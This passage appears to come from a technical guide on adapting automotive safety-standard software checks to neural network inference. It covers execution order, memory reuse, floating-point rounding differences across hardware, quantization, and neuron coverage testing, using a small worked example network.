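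Programmers have even less control over the order on a graphics processor (GPU). A GPU runs a function as many small threads, grouped into thread blocks. NVIDIA's *Programming Model* doesn't guarantee the order of the blocks and requires programmers to write functions whose blocks can run in any order, in parallel or in series. A block generally can't rely on results from another block of the same function call, with exceptions such as clusters on newer GPUs, whose blocks run simultaneously and can exchange data. Running blocks in any order suits a layer of independent nodes well, but programmers still have to enforce the order between layers, usually by starting the function for the next layer only after the previous one has finished.

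Gauffriau and colleagues observed this freedom on an NVIDIA Xavier chip when they ran each branch of their network in a separate thread. Normally, the layers of the two branches interleaved on the GPU. When the researchers delayed one branch by a second, all layers of the other branch ran first, which was also a valid order. The order of layers within each thread was fixed in advance, as aviation standards call for to make execution time predictable. But the execution time of the whole network still ranged from about 16 to 54 ms over ten runs, so a fixed order does not guarantee a fixed execution time.

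### Where order still matters

Execution order still applies to neural networks. The order set by the arrows between layers is as binding as the sequence of functions in the distance check, and real software has violated it. ONNX Runtime's *DML Graph Serialization Bug* describes a fault in the code that saves and reloads graphs. The code did not save operations in topological order, and loading crashed when an operation came before one it depended on. Several public models triggered the crash. The developers fixed it by sorting the operations before saving them.

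A crash is at least easy to notice, and a program can rule out this mistake with a simple check. LeanDojo's *IR Graph*, documentation for software that represents networks in the proof language Lean, describes a graph in which each operation must have a higher number than all the operations it depends on. This rule prevents cycles and lets a program evaluate the graph in a single pass from the lowest number to the highest.

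Memory reuse is more dangerous, because it can make an order wrong even when that order respects every arrow. Inference code stores values in areas of memory called buffers, and small processors don't have enough memory to give every value its own. *OLLA* states that a value has to stay in memory until every operation that needs it has run, after which the program can reuse the space. The memory planner in *TensorFlow Lite Micro* (2020), a runtime for very small devices, lets values share space if the program doesn't need them at the same time. *te-comp* (2026), a compiler for microcontrollers, assigns every value, even the network's inputs and outputs, a fixed position in a shared area of memory before the program runs. It chooses the position based on when the program first writes the value and last uses it.

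When the program last uses a value depends on the order. Suppose a compiler plans memory for the small network in the order h1, h2, h3, y. Three slots are enough. Slot A starts with x1, slot B with x2, and h1 goes into slot C. Nothing needs x1 after h2, so h2 can overwrite it in A. Nothing needs x2 after h3, so h3 can overwrite it in B. Finally, y overwrites h1 in C. Now suppose the program keeps this memory plan but computes h2 before h1. For the input (0.5, 0), the slots contain:

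| Step | Planned order | A | B | C | Changed order | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 0.5 | 0 | empty | | 0.5 | 0 | empty |
| 1 | h1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | h2 | 0 | 0 | empty |
| 2 | h2 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | h1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | h3 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | h3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | y | 0 | 0 | **0.5** | y | 0 | 0 | **0** |

The correct output of 0.5 raises the alert, but the changed order gives 0 and no alert. The changed order is one of the graph's six legal orders, but it fails because h1 reads slot A after h2 has replaced x1 there, which breaks the assumption that values don't change once written. In effect, the memory plan adds arrows from h1 to h2 and from both to h3, and only one of the six orders satisfies them all.

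A compiler that chooses the order and the memory plan together can avoid this fault. nnfw, for example, describes memory reuse as part of the linear executor, whose order is fixed. The risk is greater when the order and the memory plan come from different sources. *TensorFlow Lite Micro* also accepts a memory layout that the user planned in advance and stored with the model. If someone re-exports the model with its operations in a different order, the stored layout may no longer be valid.

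Recurrent networks depend on order in another way, because they feed some of their results back into the same layers at the next time step. Their graph therefore contains a cycle. Drawing a separate copy of the layers for each time step removes the cycle but puts the steps in a fixed sequence. Suppose a network estimates the distance to the car ahead by averaging each new reading with its previous estimate, starting from an estimate of 40 m. Readings of 40, 30 and 20 m give estimates of 40, 35 and 27.5 m. If the program processes the last two readings in the wrong order, the final estimate is 30 m, which is 2.5 m too far.

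Even a recurrent network leaves some freedom in the execution order. Valot and colleagues tested one that estimates a helicopter's weight from 16 successive samples. Its recurrent layers are bidirectional, so each processes the samples once forwards and once backwards. Within a layer, the 16 steps in each direction have to run in sequence, but neither direction needs the other's results, so the two sequences can interleave in about 600 million ways. None of the open-source code generators the researchers considered supported this type of layer, so they modelled the network by hand in SCADE and generated the code from that model. If a network keeps its state between inferences, the order of the inferences also matters, and the design has to specify when the program resets the state.

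The last case is a network that chooses a path at run time. It might use one group of layers for daylight and another for darkness, in which case an operation must first measure the brightness to select between them. The operation after the two groups must then take its input from the group that has just run, because the other group's buffer may still contain results from an earlier image. *SoD²* (2024), a system for optimising such networks, classes the ONNX operators If and Loop among those that require decisions during execution, so a tool can't make all of these decisions in advance.

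If and Loop also make dependencies harder to see. In ONNX, they contain their own graphs, and operations inside these graphs can read values from the surrounding graph by name. An If operation can therefore need a value that is not among its listed inputs. A scheduler that uses only the listed inputs would miss this dependency and might start the operation too early. Principle 1h is meant to prevent this kind of hidden data flow in ordinary code.

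### The adapted requirement

For a neural network, the team can replace the correct order of functions in property (a) with two conditions:

1. Every operation runs after all the operations whose results it needs.
2. No operation overwrites a buffer while another operation still needs its contents.

The results an operation needs include the earlier state of a recurrent layer, the condition that selects a branch, and any values a nested graph reads from outside.

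Neither condition is enough on its own. The changed order in the slot example meets condition 1 but still misses the alert. Computing y before updating h2 violates condition 1, even if every value has its own buffer. If both conditions hold, the proof no longer needs to assume that the program writes each value only once. The induction step requires only that a value is still in place when an operation reads it, which condition 2 ensures.

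For a network, the computation graph can take the place of the architectural design in property (a). Salay and Czarnecki suggested in 2018 that analysts might be able to extract a neural network's data-flow structure, and formats such as ONNX now store it explicitly. The team should compare the order in the inference code with the graph exported after training, not only with the compiler's optimised version. If the compiler has dropped an arrow by mistake, the optimised graph will lack that arrow too, and an order that violates it would look correct.

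## When the order of additions changes the output

The adapted requirement sets the order of operations, but not the order of additions within an operation. A node with a thousand inputs adds a thousand products, and the program can add them in any order. The order would make no difference in exact arithmetic, but processors usually use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds each sum to a limited number of digits. Two programs that both meet the requirement can therefore give slightly different outputs for the same network and input.

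### Rounding inside a sum

A floating-point number has a fixed number of significant binary digits and an exponent that sets the scale, much like scientific notation. Double precision has 53 significant bits. It can represent every whole number up to 2^53 (about 9 × 10^15), but only the even ones from there to 2^54. The sum 2^53 + 1 is exactly halfway between two representable numbers, and the usual rule for ties rounds it down to 2^53. As a result:

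(2^53 + 1) − 2^53 = 0

(2^53 − 2^53) + 1 = 1

Floating-point addition is not associative, so the grouping of the terms can change the result. Neural networks often use single precision, which has 24 significant bits, so adding 1 to 2^24 (about 16.8 million) leaves it unchanged under default rounding. Smaller numbers are also affected, because adding any two numbers of different sizes can lose the last digits of the smaller one.

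Rounding can even change the alert in the small network. Suppose the processor keeps only three significant decimal digits and the input is (0.667, 0.477). The exact output is 0.001, just above the limit of 0. Node h2 adds x1, x2 and −1, and its result depends on which two it adds first:

| Order in h2 | First step | h2 | y = h1 + 2·h2 − h3 | Alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (x1 + x2) − 1 | 1.144, rounded to 1.14 | 0.14 | 0.19 + 0.28 − 0.477 = −0.007 | no |
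| x1 + (x2 − 1) | −0.523, no rounding | 0.144 | 0.19 + 0.288 − 0.477 = 0.001 | yes |

In both rows, every node runs after its inputs are computed, and nothing overwrites a value that is still needed. With single precision, the alert can change only if the exact output is within about a ten-millionth of the limit.

### What determines the order

Programmers rarely choose the order of additions themselves. It usually follows from choices that compilers, libraries and hardware make for speed.

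Most processors have vector instructions, which apply the same calculation to several numbers at once. A 128-bit instruction handles four single-precision numbers and a 512-bit instruction handles 16. To add 64 numbers with 128-bit instructions, a program typically keeps four running totals of 16 terms each and then adds the totals. With 512-bit instructions, it keeps 16 totals of four terms each. Splitting the work between several processor cores creates further partial sums.

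The library can also affect the output, especially for convolutions, the operations in image networks that slide a small grid of weights across the image and compute a weighted sum at each position. Libraries offer several convolution algorithms, some of which transform the numbers before multiplying, so they round different intermediate values as well as adding in a different order. According to Schlögl, Hofer and Böhme (2023), in *Causes and Effects of Unanticipated Numerical Deviations in Neural Network Inference Frameworks*, TensorFlow, Google's machine learning framework, chooses an algorithm on a GPU by timing each candidate once just before the first inference and keeping the fastest. The choice can depend on how busy the hardware is at that moment.

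Batch size, the number of inputs that a network processes together, can also change the order of additions. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that each GPU core can compute complete sums by itself when the batch is large, but that the library may split each sum between several cores when the batch is small, to avoid leaving cores idle. A camera image could therefore produce slightly different outputs depending on whether the program processes it alone or with images from other cameras. *Reproducible by Seed?* (Conde, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger effect in networks that generate images. Repeating a run exactly gave identical bits, but generating the same image as part of a batch usually changed it, sometimes visibly.

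Atomic additions happen in an order that nobody controls. Each group of GPU threads adds its partial result to a shared total as soon as it finishes. The hardware ensures that no addition gets lost, but the order depends on which group finishes first. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found no other cause of differences between identical runs of language models. Without atomic additions, even different cards of the same GPU model gave identical bits, as long as the software and batch size were the same.

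These causes differ in whether they can change the output on a single device:

| Cause | Repeated runs on one device with the same settings | Another device or other settings |
|---|---|---|
| Vector instructions and number of cores | Same output | Can differ |
| Library version | Same output | Can differ |
| Batch size | Same output | Can differ |
| Algorithm chosen by timing | Can differ | Can differ |
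| Atomic additions | Can differ | Can differ |

The distinction matters most when engineers investigate a failure. If outputs differ only between devices, a test on a development computer may not exactly match the car's output, but engineers can still reproduce the failure on the car's hardware and software. If outputs vary between runs on the same device, replaying the recorded input may not reproduce the failure.

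### How much outputs differ in practice

Schlögl and colleagues ran trained image networks on 75 hardware configurations with the same version of TensorFlow and the same inputs. They grouped configurations that produced bit-identical final outputs and found up to 26 groups for a single model and input. *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant* (Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra, 2026) attributes this maximum to ResNet-18, a common image network with 18 layers. It describes all 75 configurations as x86 platforms, the family that includes most Intel and AMD processors, but 11 of them ran the network on a GPU.

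| | 64 processor (CPU) configurations | 11 GPU configurations |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of identical outputs, depending on the model | 3 to 16 | 8 to 10 |
| Variation between repeated runs | None observed | In 39 of 99 outputs |

Nine processor designs fell into five groups when each had two cores, and these groups matched the vector instructions that each processor supported. With 16 or more cores, there were only three groups, because each core's share of the work had become too small for the widest instructions.

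On GPUs, the variation came from the choice of algorithm. In 33 inferences on one NVIDIA P100, TensorFlow chose six different sequences of algorithms, which led to four different outputs. Once the researchers controlled for the causes they found, every output was repeatable, so atomic additions don't explain these results.

Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra isolated the effect of software by using a single processor, the ARM Cortex-A76 in a Raspberry Pi 5. They ran a 12-layer image classifier on 1,000 test images, first with ONNX Runtime's standard CPU code and then with XNNPACK, a library of faster routines. The outputs differed on every image. On average, they agreed in the first 14.97 of the 23 bits that store a single-precision number's significant digits. However, the predicted label didn't change for any image.

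If two numbers have the same exponent and agree in 15 of these bits, they differ by less than one part in 32,768. In the worst case, only 3 bits agreed, which allows a difference of up to an eighth. Such a large relative difference can arise when large terms cancel to nearly zero, so the absolute difference may still be tiny.

In this network, the differences mostly shrank from layer to layer. In a separate test on 50 images, outputs agreed in 2.56 bits on average after the first convolution and in 15.32 bits at the end. Schlögl and colleagues saw a similar effect after ReLU, which can remove a difference by setting both values to zero. A network can also amplify a difference, so this pattern isn't guaranteed.

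The unchanged labels are reassuring, but 1,000 images are only about 33 seconds of video at 30 images per second. No changes in 1,000 independent images would still be statistically compatible with a label-change rate of up to about 0.3%. The classifier was also small and only 63.4% accurate, so its rate is weak evidence of the rate for a pedestrian detector.

The researchers also ran the standard code on four Raspberry Pi boards, covering three processor designs, and all outputs were identical. The code may have performed the same sequence of calculations on every board, so this result doesn't show that ARM processors generally agree in floating-point arithmetic. In a related test, their installed version of ONNX Runtime used generic routines without special code for each processor.

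### Why integer sums do not depend on order

In the same experiment, a version of the network with 8-bit integers gave bit-identical outputs on all four boards and with both sets of routines. Engineers make such a version by quantizing the network. They replace its weights and intermediate values with whole numbers from −128 to 127 and store scale factors to convert them back. With a scale of 0.01, for example, the program stores 0.5 as 50. Quantization rounds individual values before and after a sum, but the additions themselves are exact, so their order doesn't matter.

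Because the total needs more bits than its terms, programs usually add the products of 8-bit numbers in a 32-bit total, which can hold values up to 2^31 − 1. The largest possible product is (−128) × (−128) = 16,384. According to *The Integer Alibi* (Chen, 2026), up to 131,071 such products are certain to fit. Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra give a limit of 131,072, which is one too many if every product is 16,384, but this makes no difference for the networks they tested.

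If a total exceeds its range, the result depends on the instruction. On ARM, the 32-bit total wraps around from the largest positive number to the most negative one. The result is wrong, but it is the same in every order because wraparound addition is also associative. A programmer can't rely on this in C, where signed integer overflow is undefined and the compiler may assume it never happens.

Saturation is different because it replaces any value beyond the limit with the limit itself. Some x86 instructions multiply 8-bit numbers, add the products in pairs and store each sum in 16 bits, with a maximum of 32,767. Suppose a node has four products: 200 × 90 = 18,000, 210 × 90 = 18,900, and two of 100 × (−90) = −9,000. The exact total is 18,900.

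| Pairing | First pair | Second pair | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both positive products together | 36,900, cut to 32,767 | −18,000 | 14,767 |
| One positive and one negative product in each pair | 9,000 | 9,900 | 18,900 |

The first total is 4,133 too low, a far larger error than floating-point rounding would normally cause. Intel's documentation for its oneDNN library warns of "potential saturation" with this instruction on processors with AVX2 or AVX-512 vector instructions. According to oneAPI's documentation, a newer instruction, VPDPBUSD, computes the same sum without saturation. Two generations of Intel processors could therefore give different results for the same integer network. Engineers can avoid saturation by limiting the weights to between −64 and 63. The sum of a pair of products then can't exceed 2 × 255 × 64 = 32,640 in size, but the weights lose one bit of precision.

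Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra attribute differing integer outputs on x86 to saturation. They base this on documentation, since they tested only ARM processors. Schlögl and colleagues' measurements don't test the claim either, because they used floating-point networks. Schlögl and colleagues also cite their earlier *Forensicability of Deep Neural Network Inference Pipelines* (2021) as reporting that fixed-point integers remove all deviations. A team that develops on an older x86 computer and deploys on ARM should test whether its own network's integer outputs differ between the two.

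The evidence for ARM is stronger. Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra also ran two larger image networks, MobileNetV2 and ResNet50V2, on two processor designs with 500 images each. All final outputs were identical. The timings suggested that the processors used different instructions, so the outputs didn't match just because the same code ran twice. On 50 of the images, the researchers also compared all the intermediate values they could read out, and these matched too.

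However, some implementations of networks with 8-bit weights store the weights as integers to save memory but convert them back to floating point before adding. Cankaya traced differences between repeated runs of a language model to atomic additions in this kind of code. Values also have to be quantized throughout the network. When Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra quantized only the input to their small classifier, the first convolution gave identical results, but the second did not.

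Even when all the sums are exact, multiplying them by scale factors can introduce rounding errors. Chen replaced one integer multiplication routine with another on the same GPU, and all 64 texts generated by a language model changed. Chen then gave both routines identical integers from each of the model's 196 integer layers. Their outputs differed in 188 layers, but only in about five values per million and never by more than one step of the output format. Such differences can arise when one routine multiplies a total by the first scale and then by the second, while another multiplies the scales together first. When Chen set all scales to powers of two, every layer matched, because multiplying by a power of two normally changes only the exponent. An engineer who wants bit-identical outputs therefore has to check how the sums are converted to outputs as well as the sums themselves.

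### Remedies and their costs

A team can fix the order of additions, use integers, or accept differences up to a stated limit.

**Fixing the order** means splitting and combining every sum the same way each time. For example, a program could always add eight partial results, numbered 1 to 8, as ((1 + 2) + (3 + 4)) + ((5 + 6) + (7 + 8)). The additions and their rounding would be the same whether one processor computed both halves or two processors computed one each. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) adds in a tree like this so that the number of GPUs sharing the work doesn't affect the result.

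Getting identical results on different types of GPU requires stricter rules, because their specialized matrix units can round differently. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that avoids these units, doesn't use timing to choose settings, and determines the order of additions from the matrix dimensions alone. The method gave identical bits on three GPU generations in all seven test cases, while NVIDIA's standard library did so in none.

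The cost of a fixed order varies widely. Thinking Machines lost about 20% of the speed of matrix multiplication by making it independent of batch size. Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2024), in *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications*, compared versions of several operations with and without a fixed order:

| Operation | Without a fixed order | With a fixed order |
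|---|---|---|
| 100 large sums on an NVIDIA V100 | 6.456 ms | 6.469 ms |
| 100 large sums on an NVIDIA GH200 | 3.019 ms | 3.155 to 3.254 ms |
| Adding values at positions given by an index (H100) | 12.8 µs | 161 µs |
| One inference of a small graph network (H100) | 2.17 ms | 3.92 ms |

There is little reason to accept a random order for plain sums, and the fastest version on an AMD GPU had a fixed order. But the indexed addition took more than twelve times as long with a fixed order, so a team has to measure the operations its own network uses. A fixed order makes the result repeatable but not more accurate. In double precision, (2^53 + 1) − 2^53 returns 0 every time, although the exact answer is 1.

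Framework settings may provide only part of this remedy. Schlögl and colleagues note that TensorFlow's deterministic option chooses the first available convolution algorithm instead of the fastest. This prevents timing from affecting the choice, but different GPUs support different algorithms, so their outputs can still differ.

Integer arithmetic is often faster as well as more repeatable. On the Cortex-A76, quantization made MobileNetV2 2.67 times as fast and ResNet50V2 5.04 times as fast. The main drawback is that quantization changes the function the network computes. In tests by Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra, the integer versions gave a different label from the floating-point versions for 2.7% of images with the small classifier, 8.0% with MobileNetV2 and 6.8% with ResNet50V2.

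For the small classifier, changing the floating-point routines altered no labels in 1,000 images, while switching to integers altered 27. Those 27 changes were concentrated among images where the classifier had low confidence, and some may have corrected a wrong label. But tests of the floating-point network don't establish how the integer version behaves, so if the car runs the integer version, the team has to test that version.

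Changing the floating-point precision is a less dependable remedy. When Schlögl and colleagues converted one network from single to half precision, the number of groups fell from nine to three, but the grouping of processors seemed haphazard. Double precision still left four groups.

**A stated tolerance** adds no run-time overhead, and a team can combine it with either of the other remedies, but the limit is hard to choose. Shanmugavelu and colleagues found that shuffling 100,000 double-precision numbers could change their sum by about 3 × 10^−13, while some tests of a quantum mechanics program allow a difference of only 10^−14. The limit has to be loose enough to accept correct code without hiding a real fault. The same problem arises in back-to-back tests of inference code.

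For most driving functions, allowing outputs to differ within a tolerance is a sensible starting point, because safety requirements concern distances, positions and detections, not the last bits of a number. Requiring bit-identical outputs makes sense if another part of the safety argument depends on them, for example because it relies on exact replay of recorded decisions. *Why can 2 times 3 sometimes equal 7* (2021), an engineer's blog post, argues that audits of a car's control system need such replays, and that tracking driver versions for them takes considerable work.

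### When a small difference matters for safety

In the distance check, a relative error of one part in 32,768 in a distance of 40 m would be about 1.2 mm. Running the check's functions in the wrong order caused an error of 0.6 m, about 500 times as much. Rounding is therefore usually a much smaller problem than reading an old value, and a team should check for an ordering fault before attributing a large difference between two runs to rounding.

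A tiny difference can still have a large effect at a decision threshold. Schlögl and colleagues searched for such a case and present one in their conference slides, an image of clothing. The network labelled it a shirt on two Intel processors, with a confidence of 0.50000011, and a coat on an AMD processor, with a listed confidence of 0.49999996. The researchers report that such changes are rare for natural inputs, but an attacker could look for them. *Adversarial Inputs for Linear Algebra Backends* (Möller, Pirch and colleagues, 2025) shows how to amplify the small differences between mathematical libraries.

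In Chen's language-model test, the risk depended strongly on the margin between the two best options. Given identical preceding text, the two integer routines produced a different next piece of text at 4.7% of 16,384 positions. The rate was 34% among the tenth of positions with the smallest margins and zero at large margins.

In a car, a score this close to the threshold is a problem even without rounding differences, because ordinary camera noise between images would probably change the decision too. A safety function that depends on such a score from a single image is fragile on any hardware. The team should address this in the design, for example by combining evidence from several images, instead of trying to make every processor round the same way.

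The position of the threshold also affects how a tolerance should work. Suppose two different processors run the same network, and a monitor switches the function off if their outputs disagree. If the monitor requires identical bits, ordinary rounding differences can trigger it. If it compares only the final decisions, scores of 0.50000011 and 0.49999996 count as a complete disagreement between "pedestrian" and "no pedestrian". Comparing the scores before the threshold, with a stated tolerance, avoids both problems.

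A tolerance on a single inference isn't enough if the network feeds results back into itself. A small difference can persist into later time steps, and if it changes a decision, the two versions' later outputs can diverge. The team should therefore compare the versions over whole input sequences and limit the difference both at each step and at the end. The tailoring record should state these limits and the hardware, library versions and batch size for which the team checked them. Any formal proof that assumes exact arithmetic needs a separate allowance for rounding.

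## What data-flow and control-flow checks show inside a network

Property (c) requires correct data flow and control flow, and ISO 26262 lists an analysis method for each. Engineers can apply both methods to a neural network's code and will usually find no errors. Neither method would detect a failure in training, because the learned function is encoded in the values of the weights, which the methods don't examine.

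### What the two analyses find in code

Data-flow analysis follows each value from where the program writes it to where the program reads it. It can find a variable that the program reads before setting, such as the temperature offset in the distance check after a cold start. It can also find a value that nothing uses, which often points to a forgotten step. For example, if no function read the corrected distance, the comparison would probably use the raw one. Finally, it can find unintended links, as when the function that counts cycles for the diagnostic log also writes to the shared distance variable.

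Control-flow analysis finds statements that no path reaches, loops without an exit, and paths that skip a necessary step. The early exit after a sensor error, which left the alert in its old state, is a fault of this kind.

Structural coverage is the share of a program's statements, branches or conditions that the tests exercise. For units, ISO 26262 lists statement coverage, branch coverage and modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. If coverage is too low, the team has to add tests or give a rationale. In ordinary code, low coverage can reveal a missing test or code that no requirement calls for.

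### The same checks on the small network

In the small network, x1 goes to h1 and h2, x2 goes to all three hidden nodes, and the hidden nodes' results go to y. The program sets every value before reading it and uses every value, so data-flow analysis finds no fault.

Inference code usually computes a whole layer as one matrix multiplication, so h3 is computed as ReLU(0·x1 + 1·x2 + 0). Data-flow analysis then reports a flow from x1 to h3, although x1 has no effect on h3 because its weight is zero. If training had wrongly set h1's weight in the output node to zero, the analysis would still report a flow from h1 to y, even though y would no longer depend on h1.

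The control flow depends on how the compiler translates ReLU. If ReLU is a single maximum instruction, the program has one path, and one test covers every statement. If ReLU is a branch and each node has its own code, the inputs (1, 0.5) and (−1, −0.5) cover every branch, because all three sums are positive for one input and negative for the other. If the nodes share one branch inside a loop, a single input such as (0.6, 0.2) is enough, because it makes the sum negative in h2 and positive in the other two nodes. MC/DC requires no further tests because each branch has only one condition.

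These results don't depend on whether the weights are correct. Suppose training had produced a factor of 0.5 instead of 2 for h2 in the output node. For the input (0.5, 1.5), y should be 0.5, which raises the alert, but the faulty network gives −1 and no alert. The inputs (1, 0.5) and (−1, −0.5) still cover every branch, and the faulty network makes the right alert decision for both.

A stricter tester could try every pattern of active nodes, where a node is active if its sum is positive. Three nodes have 2^3 = 8 patterns, but only seven can occur. h2 cannot be the only active node, because that would require x1 ≤ x2 ≤ 0 and also x1 + x2 > 1.

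| Active nodes | Input | y with the correct factor, 2 | y with the wrong factor, 0.5 | Alert in both networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (−1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | no |
| h1 | (0.5, −0.5) | 1 | 1 | yes |
| h3 | (0.2, 0.4) | −0.4 | −0.4 | no |
| h1, h2 | (2, −0.5) | 3.5 | 2.75 | yes |
| h1, h3 | (0.6, 0.2) | 0.2 | 0.2 | yes |
| h2, h3 | (0.25, 1) | −0.5 | −0.875 | no |
| All three | (1, 0.5) | 1 | 0.25 | yes |

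The faulty network makes the right decision in every row. The input (0.5, 1.5) would reveal the fault, but it has the same pattern as (0.25, 1), so a tester who tries each pattern only once can miss the fault.

Larger networks also have too many patterns to test. The upper bound on the number of patterns doubles with each added node, and for 52 nodes it is about 4.5 × 10^15. Testing them all at a million per second would take about 143 years. With only two inputs, most of these patterns can't occur, because 52 nodes in a single layer divide the plane into at most 1,379 regions. But if a layer has at least as many inputs as nodes, every pattern can occur, and a camera image has thousands of inputs.

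### Two meanings of correct data flow

For a network, "correct data flow" can mean that each value reaches the right operation with the right shape, type and range, which a team can check on the computation graph. It can also mean that each intermediate value represents what the design specifies, but a team can't check this because the design doesn't specify what the hidden nodes should represent.

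| Fault in the small network | Check that finds it |
|---|---|
| The model file contains two weights for the hidden nodes in y instead of three | Shape |
| The hidden layer stores 0.5 as the integer 50, and the output node reads it as 50 | Type, including the scale factor |
| h1 and h3 change places on the way to y | Comparison of the arrows with the exported graph |
| y can exceed the largest number that its format can store | Range |
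| The factor for h2 is 0.5 instead of 2 | None |

Shape and type checks are simple, but they miss some faults. A layer with 64 inputs and 64 outputs has a square weight matrix, so a shape check can't detect whether an export tool has swapped its rows and columns. The values h1 and h3 have the same shape and type, so these checks also miss a swap between them, even though it changes the output for (0.5, 0) from 0.5 to −0.5 and removes the alert. To find this fault, the team has to check which value reaches each input of each operation.

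For a range check, a tool starts with the permitted inputs and calculates limits for each later value. If x1 and x2 are both between 0 and 1, each hidden node is also between 0 and 1, so y is between 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 and 1 + 2 − 0 = 3. If y is an 8-bit integer with a scale of 0.01, it can only represent values up to 1.27, so the check gives a warning. The warning is false because y never exceeds 1. The simple calculation treats the hidden nodes as independent, which makes its limits safe but often too wide. In this network, h1 reaches 1 only at (1, 0) and h2 only at (1, 1), so they are never both 1.

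Range checks can also find nodes that never become active, which are the closest thing a network has to unreachable code. If both inputs stay between 0 and 0.4, the sum in h2 is at most −0.2, so h2 is always 0. This isn't necessarily a fault, because there is no requirement for h2 to do anything.

Salay and Czarnecki call control-flow and data-flow analysis specific to code, but suggest that analysts may be able to extract the control-flow structure of a decision tree and the data-flow structure of a neural network. A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. Training determines the questions, so a test set that covers every branch of the tree exercises everything the tree has learned. Training a neural network changes only its numerical parameters and leaves any branches in the code unchanged.

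### Why hidden nodes have no specification

*Traceability of Deep Neural Networks* (Aravantinos and Diehl, 2018) explains the missing specification through traceability, the practice of linking each piece of code to the requirement that justifies it. A high-level requirement such as "recognise obstacles in urban traffic" is too general to link to a line of code, so engineers split the function into parts and write requirements for those. Under DO-178C, the aviation software standard, the low-level requirements must be detailed enough for a programmer to write the code without further information.

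Aravantinos and Diehl argue that this step generally fails for functions that need a neural network. If engineers could break the problem into well-defined parts, they could program those parts. They use a network because such attempts have failed, as they did for decades in computer vision. Without low-level requirements, there are no low-level tests. A tool could still link each weight to the training examples that influenced it most, but a reviewer would learn little from this because nobody can interpret the role of a single neuron.

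The argument is too strong if it means that engineers can't specify anything between input and output. For example, an engineer can specify before training that a network that reads speed limit signs has to distinguish digits. But the argument holds for individual nodes, because that requirement doesn't specify which nodes should do this or what values those nodes should have.

As a replacement, Aravantinos and Diehl propose linking the requirements to the training data through a detailed model of the environment, with entries such as "roundabout" and "one-way street". They would also record why each new version of the network was better than the last. The safety conference SAFECOMP rejected the paper in 2019, and the preprint includes the reviews. One reviewer objected that such links give no confidence that the trained network will meet the requirements. This is a fair criticism of the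 replacement, but it doesn't weaken the diagnosis.

### Coverage criteria designed for networks

Since code coverage says so little about a network, researchers looked for a substitute that depends on the weights. *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test:

neuron coverage = neurons above the threshold in at least one test / all neurons

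The researchers ran ten randomly chosen inputs through each of 15 networks. The inputs covered every line of the Python code for every network, but neuron coverage never exceeded 34% with a threshold of 0.75. For three networks that steer a car, it was between 2.5% and 3.9%. The researchers concluded that neuron coverage is a much better measure of how thorough a test set is. Their experiment shows that neuron coverage is harder to maximise than line coverage, but not that tests with higher coverage find more faults.

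Neuron coverage can be easy to maximise. Starting from 12 images, the test-image generator in *DeepXplore* reached 100% neuron coverage of the steering networks, excluding their fully connected layers, in about 12 seconds or less. In the small network, the input (1, 0.5) alone activates all four nodes if the threshold is 0. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) reports unusual behaviour that appeared only in tests beyond 100% neuron coverage.

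Later criteria were finer. K-multisection coverage divides the range of values each neuron produced in training into k sections and counts how many sections the tests reach. Boundary coverage counts neurons that the tests push outside this range. Sun, Huang and colleagues adapted MC/DC into four criteria for pairs of neurons in neighbouring layers in *Structural Test Coverage Criteria for Deep Neural Networks*. One of them, sign-sign coverage, requires two inputs for each pair. When the input changes from one to the other, the sum of the earlier neuron changes sign, the other neurons in its layer keep their signs, and the later neuron changes sign as a result.

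In the small network, five inputs are enough for sign-sign coverage between the hidden nodes and y. Four of them are already in the table of patterns, and the fifth is (0.5, 0.4), for which y is −0.3:

| Node that changes | Inputs | y with factor 2 | y with factor 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | (0.2, 0.4) and (0.6, 0.2) | −0.4 and 0.2 | −0.4 and 0.2 |
| h2 | (0.5, 0.4) and (1, 0.5) | −0.3 and 1 | −0.3 and 0.25 |
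| h3 | (0.5, −0.5) and (0.5, 0.4) | 1 and −0.3 | 1 and −0.3 |

The seven inputs in the table of patterns, together with (0.5, 0.4), cover every possible pattern and every pair, yet the faulty network makes the right alert decision for all eight. Different inputs could have revealed the fault, but none of these criteria requires testing them.

Salay and Czarnecki (2018) judged that the standard's coverage measures don't apply directly to machine learning, but thought that neuron coverage and adapted MC/DC could serve the same purpose. They added that any test a team creates to raise coverage must also meet the requirements for the data set. Borg, Englund and colleagues (2019) were more sceptical, writing in *Safely Entering the Deep* that exhaustive coverage testing doesn't apply to deep networks. At that time, researchers had done little to test whether higher coverage finds more faults.

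### Whether higher coverage finds more faults

Most of these tests use adversarial examples, which are inputs with small, deliberate changes that make a network give a wrong answer. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, extended two common methods for creating such inputs so that they also raised neuron coverage. They generated 2,095 test sets with over 200,000 images for eight networks, two of which predict steering angles. They then calculated 64 correlations between neuron coverage and each of three desirable properties:

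| Property of the test set | Strong positive correlations | Negative correlations |
|---|---|---|
| Share of inputs that cause a wrong answer | 2 of 64 | 33 of 64 |
| How natural the images look | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| How evenly the network's answers are spread | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

The researchers warn against making neuron coverage the goal when generating tests, because raising it can make the tests worse in other ways. They don't call the measure useless. Unnatural images are a particular problem for a safety case, since a wrong answer to an image that no camera could produce is weak evidence of risk on the road.

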